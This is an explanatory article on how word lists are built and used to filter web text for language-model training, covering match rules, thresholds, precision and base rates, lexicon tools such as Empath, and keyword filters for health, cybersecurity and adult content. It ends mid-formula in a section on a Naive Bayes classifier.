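# Filtering web text with word lists: how lists for adult content and other topics are built and what they catch

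## How a word list filters web text

Word-list filtering sorts text by topic. A program checks each page for words or phrases that people take as signs of the topic, then applies a rule to the matches to decide how to treat the page. Developers of language models use the method to prepare the pretraining corpus, the large body of text from which a model first learns. Most of that text comes from the web, and much of it from Common Crawl, a non-profit that collects web pages and publishes them in a free archive, with a new release almost every month. The October 2026 release holds 2.16 billion pages, or about 371 tebibytes of uncompressed content.

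Developers discard most web text before training a model on it. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, reports starting with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl and keeping 38.7 billion, about 15%, after a series of automatic checks. The first check dropped every page whose web address contained a banned word or part of a word. Later checks covered length, repetition and language. Even after such filtering, far too much text remains for anyone to read. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) puts the training text of its Apertus 1.5 models at 17 trillion tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model processes. Looking up words in that much text takes a computer relatively little work, which explains much of the method's appeal.

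Developers remove topics for different reasons. The developers of a German model for mobile phones, in *From Data to Device* (2026), filtered out profanity to improve the quality of training and the model's behaviour. Others want to keep a model from acquiring an ability. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford tested this by removing medical text from the training data, arguing that adversaries can easily get around safeguards added after training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did the same with text on biology relevant to weapons in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), because anyone who downloads an open model can retrain it. The EU's AI Act adds a legal reason, since providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's form for it, the *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training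 Content* (2025), has a question on how they avoid or remove illegal content, with "blacklists, keywords, and model-based classifiers" as examples. The Swiss institute answered by describing a classifier, which is a trained model that scores a whole text for a topic instead of looking up single words.

Word lists are one of several methods for filtering web text. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) read 55 technical reports on English language models and sorted the approaches to harmful text into eight kinds, with word lists under "rule-based". They also found that most developers now withhold their filtering code and describe their filters in very general terms, so outsiders can examine filters closely mainly in open projects.

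### From page to decision

The program first normalises the text. It removes the page's layout code, converts capitals to lowercase so that one entry matches both "Porn" and "PORN", and reduces different encodings of a character to one. Some writers disguise words. Veale (2024), in *From Guard Rails to Epic Fails*, gives the example of the spammer's "v1agra", which a word list misses unless normalisation turns the digit back into a letter.

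The filter then compares the text with the entries on the list. A substring match counts wherever the letters of an entry occur, even inside a longer word. A whole-word match requires a boundary on both sides, such as a space or a full stop. A phrase match requires several words in a row, which helps when no single word identifies the topic. *Automatically Generating a Large, Culture-Specific Blocklist for China* (2018), a study of web censorship, gives the example of "destroy the Communist Party", which expresses dissent only as a whole phrase. According to the same study, word boundaries are hard to find in Chinese because writers usually put no spaces between words. Software has to guess where each word ends, and different guesses can give a phrase very different meanings.

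Substring matching produces the best-known errors. Letters two to five of Scunthorpe, a town in northern England, spell an obscenity. *Taboo toponymy*, a post on the linguists' blog Language Log, recounts that the internet provider AOL temporarily shut out subscribers there in 1996. Programmers still call this the Scunthorpe problem. In May 2020, Twitter's pornography filter kept the name of Dominic Cummings, then chief adviser to the British prime minister, off its list of trending topics while he dominated the political news. Misspellings of his name trended instead, according to the *Guardian* report in Language Log's *The Scunthorpe effect rides again*.

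Some programmers knowingly accept such errors. Darius Kazemi's WordFilter, a tool for automated Twitter accounts, matches substrings because insults often appear inside longer made-up words. Veale observes that it also blocks "homology". An automated account can generate another sentence to replace a harmless one that was blocked, but filtering a pretraining corpus this way removes the whole page containing the match.

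Whole-word matching avoids these accidents but requires a longer list, since every inflected form needs its own entry. *LDNOOBW V2*, a multilingual collection of bad-word lists, has 304 entries for Swedish and 12,639 for Polish. Its compilers attribute the Polish figure to grammatical variation. Whole-word matching also blocks a word regardless of its meaning in context. *Cyber-Liberties Update* (1995), a newsletter of the American Civil Liberties Union, reported that AOL banned "breast" from its public boards that year and relented after several days of protest by breast cancer patients.

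A developer can also use different match rules for different words. The pipeline in *FLUX* (2026) checks web addresses against three lists. Entries on the first count only between hyphens or dots, entries on the second count anywhere, and entries on the third, which are weaker signs, count only when two occur together. On 10,000 archive files from a 2025 crawl, these checks removed 343, 2,545 and 396 pages respectively. These counts are not a fair comparison of the rules, because the lists also differ and each check applied only to pages that had passed the previous one.

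The filter counts each match as a hit and compares the total with a hit threshold. The strictest rule acts on a single hit. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) describes how Google researchers applied this rule when they made the C4 corpus from Common Crawl, excluding any document that contained a word from their blocklist. *Fietje* (2024) describes the same rule for a Dutch model's training data, with a list that included "zak", an ordinary word for a bag that is also used as an insult. Its appendix acknowledges the ambiguity but explains that the model was already trained and needed only high-quality text for further training.

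Other filters require more evidence. O'Brien and colleagues flag documents that contain at least two blocklist terms. *From Data to Device* uses the ratio of profane words to all words, so a long page can contain more profane words than a short one and still pass. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) scores web addresses by the words in them, giving worse words more weight. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) blocks a whole host when the share of its pages with banned expressions exceeds a small threshold.

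Most filters remove pages above the threshold, but a developer can instead label them and leave the decision to whoever trains on the corpus. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes this approach for adult pages in OSCAR 22.01, which were found by looking up addresses in a list of about 3.7 million records. A filter can also pass the pages to a classifier. In the corpus of O'Brien and colleagues, about 92% of pretraining documents fell below the threshold and needed no further check. For the data of the final training stage, they tried the word list both alone and followed by a classifier. The word list alone removed 9.36% of documents, and the two together removed 4.96%, so the classifier kept nearly half of what the word list had flagged.

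A filter can also remove less than a whole page. Rathi and Radford used a classifier to pick out single tokens and removed only those. They report that this reduced unwanted abilities as much as removing whole documents did, with less harm to the abilities they wanted to keep.

### Where the entries come from

Developers obtain their lists in five ways:

- They borrow one, as the makers of C4 did with the Shutterstock list, which programmers had first compiled to keep bad words out of search suggestions.
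- They write one by hand, as the researchers behind *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) did when they collected terms such as "Superintelligence" to find text about AI turning against people.
- They mine one from texts on the topic, by extracting the phrases that set those texts apart, as in the study of Chinese censorship.
- They grow one from a few example words, by adding words that occur in similar contexts.
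- They have a language model write one, as O'Brien and colleagues did from 24,453 documents on biology.

### Precision and recall

Over-removal happens when a filter removes text it was not meant to, and under-removal happens when it misses text it should have removed. Precision and recall measure these errors. Precision is the share of flagged pages that are on the target topic, and recall is the share of pages on that topic that the filter flags.

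A filter can have high recall but low precision. Suppose 2% of 1,000,000 pages, or 20,000, are adult. A filter with 90% recall removes 18,000 of them and misses 2,000. If it also flags 5% of the other 980,000 pages, it wrongly removes 49,000. Only 18,000 of the 67,000 removed pages are adult, so its precision is about 27%. Nearly three quarters of the removed pages are not adult, even though the filter keeps 95% of such pages.

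The cause is the base rate, the share of pages that belong to the topic in the first place. If b is the base rate, r the recall and f the share of other pages that the filter flags, then

precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f).

If adult pages make up 10% of the corpus instead of 2%, the same filter's precision rises to about 67%. Precision measured on a test set where half the pages are adult is therefore a poor estimate of precision on a crawl where few are.

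Developers who worry more about missing unwanted text than about removing harmless text will accept low precision. The Japanese corpus paper states in a footnote that its block list favours recall, to reduce harmful behaviour in the trained model, and consequently contains many harmless sites. *Alignment Pretraining* required its list to catch all 230 examples of the unwanted text in a hand-labelled set while removing less than 10% of the training data. These targets allow a lot of over-removal. If the unwanted text made up 1% of a corpus and a filter caught all of it by removing 10%, nine in ten removals would be mistakes.

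The developer can adjust this trade-off by changing the threshold. *Language ID in the Wild* (2020) does this with word lists for identifying languages, dropping a sentence if fewer than a chosen percentage of its words appear in a list of known words. Veale argues that short lists achieve little and long ones block too much, and cites a 2016 experiment in which the writer Ian Bogost ran an English dictionary through a Coca-Cola app to find which words it blocked. They included "capitalism", "igloo" and "taco".

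### Why long pages are more exposed

The 5% in the example is an average over pages of very different lengths. Suppose that innocent hits fall at random, at a rate of p per word. A single word then escapes being a hit with probability 1 − p, and all n words of a page escape with probability (1 − p)^n. Under a one-hit rule, the chance that the filter flags an innocent page is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If innocent hits occur once per 5,000 words on average, the chance of at least one is about 8% for a 400-word page and 24% for a 1,400-word page. Adding entries to the list raises the rate of innocent hits, since each entry has its own innocent uses. If the rate doubles, the chances rise to about 15% and 43%.

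A two-hit rule also keeps pages with exactly one hit. The probability of exactly one hit is np(1 − p)^(n−1), and subtracting it from the one-hit rule's removal rate leaves about 0.3% at 400 words and 3% at 1,400. The longer pages are still removed about ten times as often. A threshold on hits per word instead removes short pages more often, because one stray hit makes up a larger share of a short text. The table compares the rules at p = 1/5,000.

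| Words on the page | One hit | Two hits | One hit per 200 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 0.02% | 2% |
| 400 | 8% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 1,400 | 24% | 3% | under 0.001% |

This is only a model, because real hits cluster. Once a rare word has occurred in a document, it is more likely to occur there again than its average frequency would suggest. Linguists call this burstiness, and *Variation of word frequencies in Russian literary texts* (2015) finds that it is generally more pronounced for rarer words. Grammatical words cluster less. *Statistical Patterns in Written Language* (2014) examines a Spanish text in which the words for "and" and "the" are spaced almost randomly. Word lists consist mostly of rarer, topical words.

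Topical words tend to cluster, which weakens the protection that requiring a second hit gives innocent pages. *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora* (2020) reports Kenneth Church's finding from 2000 that if a topical word has probability p of occurring once in a text, its probability of occurring twice is about p/2, where independence would give p². If innocent hits behaved like that, a 400-word page with an 8% chance of one hit would have about a 4% chance of two, more than ten times the figure in the table. The pages at risk would be those on a neighbouring subject. An article on breast cancer screening may use "breast" thirty times, so a threshold of two or three repeated hits would not protect it. On pornographic pages clustering helps the filter, since a page with one hit will usually have several, and raising the threshold from one to two should reduce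 recall only slightly.

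## Word lists that label topics such as health and fashion

Social scientists labelled text with word lists decades before developers of language models used them as filters. The General Inquirer, one such dictionary, dates from 1966. Many researchers now use Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a hand-compiled and extensively tested dictionary that sorts words into categories such as health, money and sadness. Each category is a keyword cluster, a group of related words that represent one topic. A program counts the words in a text that belong to each cluster and usually divides by the total number of words, so a 13-word sentence containing "scream" and "rage" scores 2/13, or about 0.15, for anger.

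LIWC has only 40 categories for topics and emotions, many of them with fewer than 100 words, and none for violence or social media (Fast, Chen and Bernstein, 2016, *Empath*). To add a category by hand, somebody has to think of the words, and people are bad at this. King, Lam and Roberts (2017), in *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, asked 43 people, mostly politics students, for keywords that would pick out posts about Obamacare, the US health insurance reform, from 10,000 tweets containing "healthcare". The median list had eight words. Together the lists contained 149 different words, 66% of which appeared on only one person's list. When the same people listed words for the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, the median was seven, and 59% of the different words appeared on only one person's list.

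Nearly all of these words look relevant once someone has written them down. King and colleagues conclude that people recall keywords poorly but recognise them well, and they cite psychological research in which seeing part of a set makes the rest harder to recall. The choice of list also affected what a researcher would find. When King and colleagues collected tweets with each of the 43 lists about the bombing, the average sentiment of some collections was strongly negative, while that of others was positive because their lists had picked up messages of community spirit.

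### Word vectors and cosine similarity

Empath, a tool built by Fast and colleagues, finds words for a list so that people don't have to recall them all. A researcher supplies a few seed words, and the program looks for others that occur in similar contexts. To compare contexts, it represents each word as a vector, a list of 150 numbers. The vectors come from a small neural network trained on a large body of text to predict which words occur near each other. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors, and words that occur fewer than thirty times in the training text get none.

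Cosine similarity measures how far two vectors A and B point in the same direction:

cos(A, B) = A · B / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

Here A · B is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers, and ‖A‖ is the length of A. For example, suppose each word had two numbers instead of 150, with A = (3, 4) and B = (4, 3). The products add up to 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling A to (6, 8) doesn't change the similarity, because it depends only on the directions of the vectors. Vectors at right angles, such as (3, 4) and (4, −3), have a similarity of 0.

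The words nearest to "depressed" in Empath's vectors are "sad" (0.75), "heartbroken" (0.74) and "suicidal" (0.73). "Sick" is seventh, at 0.69, evidently because writers use it near the same words as "depressed". In a text about flu, though, it would wrongly suggest depression.

### How Empath builds a category

Fast and colleagues trained the vectors on 1.8 billion words of amateur fiction from the website Wattpad. They chose fiction because its writers describe feelings and physical surroundings more explicitly than most people do on the web. They took category names and seeds from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, such as that shirts and hats are articles of clothing. They started with 200 common relationships of this kind, removed redundant ones by hand and chose two to five seeds per category. The seeds for emotional categories came from a published hierarchy of emotions.

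The program then adds up the vectors of the category name and the seeds:

query = v(clothing) + v(shirt) + v(hat)

The words whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to this sum become candidates. For clothing they include "blazer", "vest", "sweater" and "blouse", but also "plaid" and "wearing".

In the last step, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged the candidates. Three workers rated each word as unrelated, weakly related, related or strongly related to the category, and the word stayed if at least two rated it weakly related or better. In the fashion category, the workers kept "stylist", "shoe", "tailor", "salon" and "trendy" and rejected "yoga". The paper includes no sample from the health category. Across all 200 categories, workers accepted 96% of the candidates, and the check cost $840. Of the rejected words, 36% had one worker's vote in their favour, so the check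 involved a fair amount of judgement.

The "weakly related" standard is lenient, as the longer lists in Fast and colleagues' presentation slides show. The "hipster" category consists largely of fashion words such as "stylish", "outfit" and "vintage", but it also contains "looking", "label", "design" and "converse", which is both a brand of shoe and an ordinary verb. The "violence" category contains "feel", "mean", "bad" and "minor". A researcher who compares average scores over thousands of texts can tolerate such entries if they raise all the averages by about the same amount. But a filter is applied to each page separately, and if one match is enough to remove a page, this violence list would remove any page containing "feel".

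Empath's categories also overlap. The software's documentation, *empath client*, shows output for 194 built-in categories, with "health" separate from "medical_emergency", and "fashion" separate from "clothing", "beauty" and "sexual". In its first example, the sentence "he hit the other person" scores 0.2 each for violence, pain and movement, because one of its five words counts towards all three. Anyone using such scores to sort pages needs a further rule to decide each page's topic.

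### What the agreement with LIWC measures

Fast and colleagues tested the method by rebuilding 12 of LIWC's categories, including health but not fashion, with up to five seeds chosen to approximate each one. They counted hits from both tools in about 3,500 tweets, reviews, forum posts and chapters of classic novels. They computed the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two sets of counts rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relationship. The correlation averaged 0.900 before the crowd check and 0.906 after it. For health, it rose from 0.866 to 0.898.

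Two older hand-made dictionaries do no better. On the categories they share with LIWC, the General Inquirer reaches 0.876 and the emotion dictionary EmoLex reaches 0.899. By this measure, using a computer to expand a few seed words can replace a lot of manual work.

The correlations are weaker evidence for filtering than they appear. If one list always produced twice as many hits as another, the two would correlate perfectly, but the first would flag more pages at a fixed hit threshold. The test also did not check whether the documents with health words were about health, so both tools could be making the same mistakes. Fast and colleagues acknowledge that two lexicons can match statistically while one has fewer false positives.

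In their other experiments, replacing a seed with a synonym usually made little difference, but dropping a seed that alone covered part of the topic did matter. The death category started from "bury", "coffin", "kill" and "corpse". Without "kill", it lost words such as "war" and "murder", and its agreement with LIWC fell to 0.82. A health category with seeds only for illness would presumably miss words about exercise and diet.

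The training text also affects agreement. With vectors trained on Google News, average agreement fell to 0.84. The work category dropped to 0.69, although death improved to 0.91. Fast and colleagues suggest that an online fashion forum might give a fuller sense of style than fiction. The later *Lexicons on Demand* (2017) describes vectors trained on Reddit and the *New York Times* as well as Wattpad.

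The crowd check, by contrast, made no statistically significant difference to overall agreement, and it made some categories worse. For example, workers removed "semester" from the work category, although LIWC includes it. A stricter standard for accepting words made the results even worse because it removed many more words, and the loss of recall outweighed the gain in precision.

A well-chosen word can take on a new meaning after the list is finished. *Psychometric Analysis and Coupling of Emotions Between State Bulletins and Twitter* (2020) describes a study of tweets in India early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Empath counted "positive" as a sign of positive emotion, but people often used it to say that someone had tested positive. The researchers went through the most frequent words and word pairs by hand and reassigned them.

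### Starting from documents instead of seeds

Another way to find entries is to compare texts on the topic with other texts. Ghenai, in *Catching Zika Fever*, compiled a medical word list by comparing each word's frequency in Wikipedia's pages on infectious diseases with its frequency in Wikipedia as a whole. Words that are much more frequent in the disease pages are candidates for the list. This method requires pages already known to be on the topic.

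King and colleagues also start from such a collection, but they use it to find more documents before looking for words. The user supplies a reference set of texts on the topic and a larger search set of mixed texts. The program trains classifiers to tell the two sets apart, then applies them to the search set. The texts that a classifier mistakenly assigns to the reference set become the target group. They resemble the reference set closely, so they are the most likely to be on the topic, and they can contain vocabulary that the reference set lacks.

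Next it ranks every word by how well it separates the target group from the rest of the search set. Suppose a word occurs in a target texts and b other texts, and is absent from c target texts and d others. Up to a constant, its score is

a! b! / (a + b + 1)! × c! d! / (c + d + 1)!

With four target texts and four others, a word that occurs in all four target texts and none of the others scores 1/5 × 1/5 = 1/25. A word that occurs in two texts of each group scores 1/30 × 1/30 = 1/900, or 1/36 as much. A word that occurs in all four other texts and no target text also scores 1/25, so the program keeps two ranked lists, one of words that indicate the topic and one of words that count against it.

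The user picks words from both lists and can run the program again with them. Empath's workers also judge terms that a computer proposes, but they only rate how closely a word relates to a category name. A user of King and colleagues' program is building a search and can read the texts that a word matches. The second list, of words to exclude, helps with ambiguous words. After the terrorist attacks in Paris in November 2015, the word "paris" also matched tweets about the upcoming climate conference. The program proposed excluding "climate" and "conference", which let King and colleagues keep "paris" in the search.

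They tested a single run of the program, with no human choices, on tweets about the Boston bombing. It had to find 4,291 tweets about the attack among 9,892 others that mentioned Boston in the days before it. Its top words for identifying tweets about the attack included "fbi", "arrest" and "prayforboston", and its top words for ruling tweets out included "celtic", "game" and "sox". It put "tsarnaev", the bombers' surname, on the wrong list, which a person would have noticed at once. Even so, its top 145 words had about the same recall as the 145 words that the 43 people had produced together, and generally much higher precision.

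In that test, about 30% of the search set was on the topic. When King and colleagues reduced this share to 1%, precision fell sharply after the first few words, so a list for a rare topic may need much more pruning.

### Gender and the neighbours of a word

Vectors reflect whatever the training text puts in similar contexts, and a shared context can come from something other than a shared topic. Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings*, studied two widely used sets of English vectors, GloVe and fastText, both trained on Common Crawl. For each word w they compared its similarity to a set A of words for one gender with its similarity to a set B of words for the other:

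association(w) = (mean of cos(w, a) − mean of cos(w, b)) / standard deviation of cos(w, x)

The means are taken over the words a in A and b in B, and the standard deviation is taken over both sets together. A positive result shows that the word is closer to A than to B.

Researchers took the 1,000 words most associated with each gender in a set of word vectors and used a clustering program to group them by similarity, without choosing the topics in advance. The male-associated clusters included technology companies, engineering, religion, sports and violence, while the female-associated clusters included sexual content, slurs against women, appearance and kitchen terms.

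This is awkward for a list grown from neighbours. Suppose a developer wants a fashion cluster and starts from "dress", "lipstick" and "handbag". The similarity of a candidate w to the sum of the seed vectors is

cos(w, query) = (v(w) · v(dress) + v(w) · v(lipstick) + v(w) · v(handbag)) / (‖v(w)‖ ‖query‖)

If all three seeds are associated with women, each one slightly raises the score of any candidate word with the same association, whether the word concerns clothes or sex. Adding more seeds of this kind strengthens this effect as well as the signal for fashion. Seeds associated with men, such as "necktie" and "barber", would offset it. Conversely, a list for adult content grown from sexual words about women could take in words for women's clothes and bodies that are common on fashion and health pages.

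How many such words would get through depends on the seeds and the similarity cutoff, and Caliskan and colleagues measured associations, not the performance of filters. But a check like Empath's would be poor protection against them. A worker asked whether "lingerie" is at least weakly related to sexual content can reasonably answer yes, and would also be right to answer yes for fashion. A filter's developer needs to know what share of the pages containing "lingerie" are pornographic, which ratings of single words don't measure.

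GloVe and fastText also give each word only one vector, however many meanings it has, so a word's neighbours can come from several topics.

### Twelve keyword sets and 20 billion posts

A single ambiguous entry in a word list matches more irrelevant text as the collection grows. For *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Ahmed, Nepal and Kautz (2026) searched Reddit for discussion of the ideas behind Make America Healthy Again (MAHA), a US health movement. They wrote keyword sets for 12 themes, including vaccines, food, exercise, fluoride and masks. They ran the keywords over about 20 billion submissions and comments from 2020 to 2025, because searching only health forums would have missed too much. Reddit had banned the largest relevant forum, and the discussion was spread over thousands of others.

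The search first looked for any keyword from any theme, which quickly reduced the archive, and then sorted the matches by theme. After removing bots, non-English text and posts of three words or fewer, Ahmed and colleagues had 234 million submissions and 1.3 billion comments, about one in thirteen of the original posts. Many of these had nothing to do with the movement. The keyword "shot", for example, matched discussions of both vaccines and guns.

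Ahmed and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to separate relevant matches from the rest, and reported a precision of 0.982 and a recall of 0.974. They measured both on examples selected partly by their similarity to model queries. For each theme, they drew 28,800 posts at random from the keyword matches and compared them with 100 model queries on that theme, using vectors that represent whole texts. Posts with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 became candidates for the positive examples, and about 14,000 remained after a review by hand. Negative examples came mainly from posts with a similarity below 0.2. They then replaced the easy negatives with the 20,000 that were hardest for a classifier to label correctly. They tested the classifier with ten-fold cross-validation, training it ten times on nine tenths of the examples and testing it each time on the remaining tenth.

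So the scores measure performance on posts that were mostly either very close to a model query or very far from one. The chosen classifier also worked from text vectors, the same kind of information used to pick the examples. A keyword filter most needs help with the posts in between, such as those that mention vaccines in passing or joke about them, but the test included few of these apart from the confusing negatives.

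Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of posts that are relevant. If the test pool held 14,000 positives and 20,000 negatives, about 41% of it was relevant, and the reported scores imply that the classifier wrongly accepted about 1.2% of irrelevant posts. If only 5% of the real keyword matches were relevant, the same error rates would give a precision of about 80%.

A later stage of the study suggests that precision did fall. Ahmed and colleagues discarded small threads, leaving 1.2 million submissions and 45 million comments that had passed the classifier. They then used a language model to check whether each post really discussed one of the themes, which left 478,626 submissions and 18.1 million comments, roughly 40% of each. If 98% of the posts had been relevant, an accurate check would have removed about 2%. The language model must have discarded some relevant posts too,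 since it scored only 0.76 on F1, which combines precision and recall, when tested on 1,000 hand-labelled posts. But errors of that size are unlikely to account for the whole difference.

Later stages could not recover text that the keywords missed, such as replies like "agreed" or "same here", which can express support for a view without using any of its vocabulary. The keywords also could not distinguish opinions, since people who defend vaccines and people who attack them use mostly the same words. Ahmed and colleagues left that distinction to the language model.

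### A keyword bank for cybersecurity

Technical vocabulary ought to suit word lists better, because specialists coin terms that other people rarely use. The cybersecurity list in the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* by Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) is a fair test of this. The team, mostly from the networking company Cisco, wanted to find out how much security content was in public datasets for post-training, the stage at which a model learns to follow instructions. Their list had 795 entries, including "encryption" and "SQL injection", plus patterns that match standard identifiers such as the ID numbers of known software vulnerabilities.

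In the first runs, a handful of entries caused a large share of the false positives. They included everyday words such as "policy", "secure" and "sandbox", and abbreviations such as "APT", "DOS" and "C2". The matching ignored capitals, so "APT" (advanced persistent threat) also matched the adjective "apt". Weerawardhena and colleagues stopped counting 17 entries, about 2% of the list, towards the threshold.

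Even then, one keyword match was enough to flag a prompt, and a classifier made the final decision. The table compares the two stages. The density column gives the average share of a flagged prompt made up of keywords, including the 17 dropped entries.

| Dataset | Prompts flagged by keywords | Left after the classifier | Share left | Keyword density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenOrca | 37,451 | 8,555 | 23% | 0.8% |
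| Tülu 2 | 8,021 | 4,309 | 54% | 1.3% |
| Open Platypus | 184 | 100 | 54% | 1.6% |
| Nemotron Safety | 216 | 170 | 79% | 2.0% |
| Tülu 3 | 17,264 | 13,083 | 76% | 2.4% |
| WizardLM | 1,479 | 1,198 | 81% | 2.7% |
| Nemotron Chat | 806 | 711 | 88% | 3.5% |
| Alpaca | 172 | 168 | 98% | 14.4% |

If the classifier was right, the precision of the same keyword list at the same threshold ranged from 23% to 98% across datasets. The share of flagged prompts that survived rose with keyword density almost without exception. The average number of hits does not explain the range, since flagged prompts in Alpaca had fewer hits (1.2) than those in OpenOrca (1.4). Eight averages are weak evidence, but the link with density is what one would expect if long prompts, like long pages, collect more stray hits when one hit is enough to flag them.

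Many listed words close together can still mislead about what kind of text they appear in. One example from Weerawardhena and colleagues is a request for a free-verse poem about security controls as the guardians of a fortress. Follow-up requests use technical vocabulary, including "decryption" and the names of two organisations that publish security frameworks, "MITRE" and "NIST", although the task is to write a poem.

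The second fault was that the list contained only English terms, so the program missed security prompts in other languages. Weerawardhena and colleagues used a language detector to exclude non-English prompts from the analysis. That was sensible for an estimate, which then applied only to English. It would not help a developer who used the same list to remove security text from a multilingual corpus, because most of the non-English pages on the topic would stay in.

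## Word lists written for pornographic pages

Most pornographic websites are easy to recognise. They display an adult-content warning, and many put category names and tags in their web addresses to rank higher in search engines. *Efficient filtering of adult content using textual information* (Largillier, Peyronnet and Peyronnet, 2015) describes a filter that uses these features and is intended to keep adult sites out of a search index. The French search engine Qwant paid for part of the work.

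The filter first rejects pages from blacklisted sites, pages with an adults-only warning and pages with addresses ending in ".xxx". It checks the rest against twelve word lists in English and French.

| List | Entries | What it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Address terms | 27 | Addresses with words such as "porn" or the names of adult sites |
| Brands | 34 | Mentions of producers and major adult sites |
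| English categories | 222 | The usual sections of English-language sites |
| Categories on French sites | 593 | The same for French sites, in French or English |
| French categories | 79 | Category names in French only |
| Sensitive English terms | 100 | The most extreme topics, including child abuse and rape |
| French words | 163 | Erotic fiction |
| Performers | 8,825 | Names of male and female performers |
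| Typical searches | 716 | Phrases such as "porn gallery" |
| Very common terms | 11 | Words found on many adult sites, such as "sex" and "xxx" |
| English tags | 2,000 | The most frequent labels on pornographic videos |
| French tags | 69 | The same in French |

Each list can catch pages that the others miss. The biggest adult sites often have brand names with no sexual word in them, so a list of generic terms would miss their addresses. Erotic stories may have no category menu or tags, which explains the separate list of French words. The program matches substrings in addresses, so "sex" would also count in the University of Essex's address, but one match does not decide the result by itself.

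### From counts to a decision

For each list except the address terms, the program counts the hits on a page and calculates the share of the list's entries that appear there and the share of the page's words that are on the list. If a 400-word page contains "sex" six times, "porn" twice, and no other entry from the list of 11 common terms, the three values are 8, 2/11 (18%), and 8/400 (2%).

Unlike a hit threshold, the second number separates pages that repeat one listed word from pages that contain many different ones. An article on breast cancer may repeat a listed word many times and still contain only one entry from the list, while the front page of a video site contains dozens of different category names. Largillier and colleagues found both shares useful, since an adult site is unlikely to cover just one category.

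The eleven lists give three numbers each, which makes 33. The counts of address terms in the domain name and in the whole address, plus the number of images on the page, bring the total to 36.

A program called C5.0 then learned how to combine these numbers from 226 hand-picked pages, 120 of them adult. It builds decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no questions. One of the trees works like this:

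1. If more than 5% of the sensitive English terms occur on the page, which means at least six of the 100, call it adult.
2. Otherwise, if more than 1.005025% of the page's words are on the list of French words, call it adult.
3. Otherwise, if more than 0.7667032% of its words are on the list of French categories, call it adult.
4. Otherwise, call it safe.

The odd percentages equal 2/199 and 7/913, so the program probably took each one from a single training page. The rules may therefore fit a small set of examples too closely.

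C5.0 built ten trees, giving more weight each time to the pages that earlier trees had misclassified, and it classified a page as adult if most trees did. Largillier and colleagues also set the penalty for missing an adult page at 20 times the penalty for flagging a safe one. If p is the chance that a page is adult, the expected penalty is 20p for letting it through and 1 − p for flagging it. In principle, the program should flag every page for which p is above 1/21, or about 5%.

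### How well it worked

Individual trees misclassified between 3.5% and 23% of the training pages, while the ten together misclassified none. A perfect score on 226 pages means little when the program can choose from 36 numbers, so Largillier and colleagues tested the trees on 1,153 new pages.

| | Flagged as adult | Kept as safe |
|---|---|---|
| 839 adult pages | 821 | 18 |
| 314 safe pages | 14 | 300 |

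The filter's recall was 97.9% and its precision 98.3%, but 73% of the test pages were adult, far more than in most crawls. The filter flagged 4.5% of the safe pages. If only 2% of a crawl were adult, the same error rates would give a precision of about 31%. Precision on a real crawl could be even lower, because Largillier and colleagues describe the safe test pages as "totally safe", which suggests they included few difficult cases, such as sex education.

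The blacklist could make these errors worse. Once the filter has flagged three pages from a website, it adds the whole site to the blacklist. If errors fell at random on 4.5% of safe pages, a harmless site with 100 pages would have about an 83% chance of being blacklisted. In practice, errors probably cluster on certain sites, so the filter would blacklist a few harmless sites but not most. Largillier and colleagues tested the filter without the blacklist, though they expected the blacklist to improve accuracy.

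They examined the adult pages that the filter missed. Some video sites have almost no text to match, and the filter also did poorly on the sexuality sections of general discussion forums. They argue that the video sites hardly matter to a search engine, because a page without text rarely matches a query. Such pages would also matter little in a pretraining corpus, since a language model trained on text doesn't learn from the videos. The forum pages are a more serious gap, because they consist of text.

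### When names match the wrong people

More than two thirds of the entries are performers' names. For 63% of the training pages, the decision trees used the share of the listed names that appeared on the page, and for 51% they used the share of the page's words that were listed names. But many performers have ordinary names. Peter North, for example, is the professional name of a Canadian performer with more than 2,000 film credits and the name of a former vice-chancellor of Oxford University.

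Largillier and colleagues do not describe any check for such coincidences or analyse the 14 safe pages their filter flagged. The one tree they print in full uses no names, so it is unclear how many matching names it takes to affect a decision.

Pages that list many people are the most likely to include a name that matches a performer's. If each name on a page had a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching, a page of race results with 500 names would have a 39% chance of at least one match. A biography repeats the same name many times, so a single shared name can produce many matches. The lists of category names and tags offer some protection, since neither kind of page is likely to contain many of those terms.

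A program that collects names automatically from adult sites would also list some people who have no connection with pornography. Google has a help page for such people when their names bring up pornography in search results, and explains there that one reason is that adult sites fill their pages with irrelevant keywords.

Categories and tags can be ambiguous too. Murdock, Clarke and colleagues (2016) point out in the workshop proceedings *Search and Exploration of X-rated Information* that "snake", "cougar" and "swimsuit" all have adult connotations. "Bikini" can mean swimwear, a group of islands or a ham and cheese sandwich. Combining lists helps, because "cougar" beside twenty category names is much stronger evidence that a page is pornographic than "cougar" alone.

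### A classifier without hand-made lists

Behrendt (2022), in *Classifying Adult Content Using Naive Bayes*, dispensed with hand-made lists. His program counts how often every word occurs on adult and on other training pages. It estimates the probability of a word w in a class c, adding one to each count so that an unseen word does not get a probability of zero:

P(w | c) = (count of w in c + 1) / (sum over all words v of (count of v in c + 1))

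To classify a page, it multiplies these probabilities together:

odds that the page is adult = P(adult) / P(other) × product over the page's words of P(w | adult) / P(w | other)

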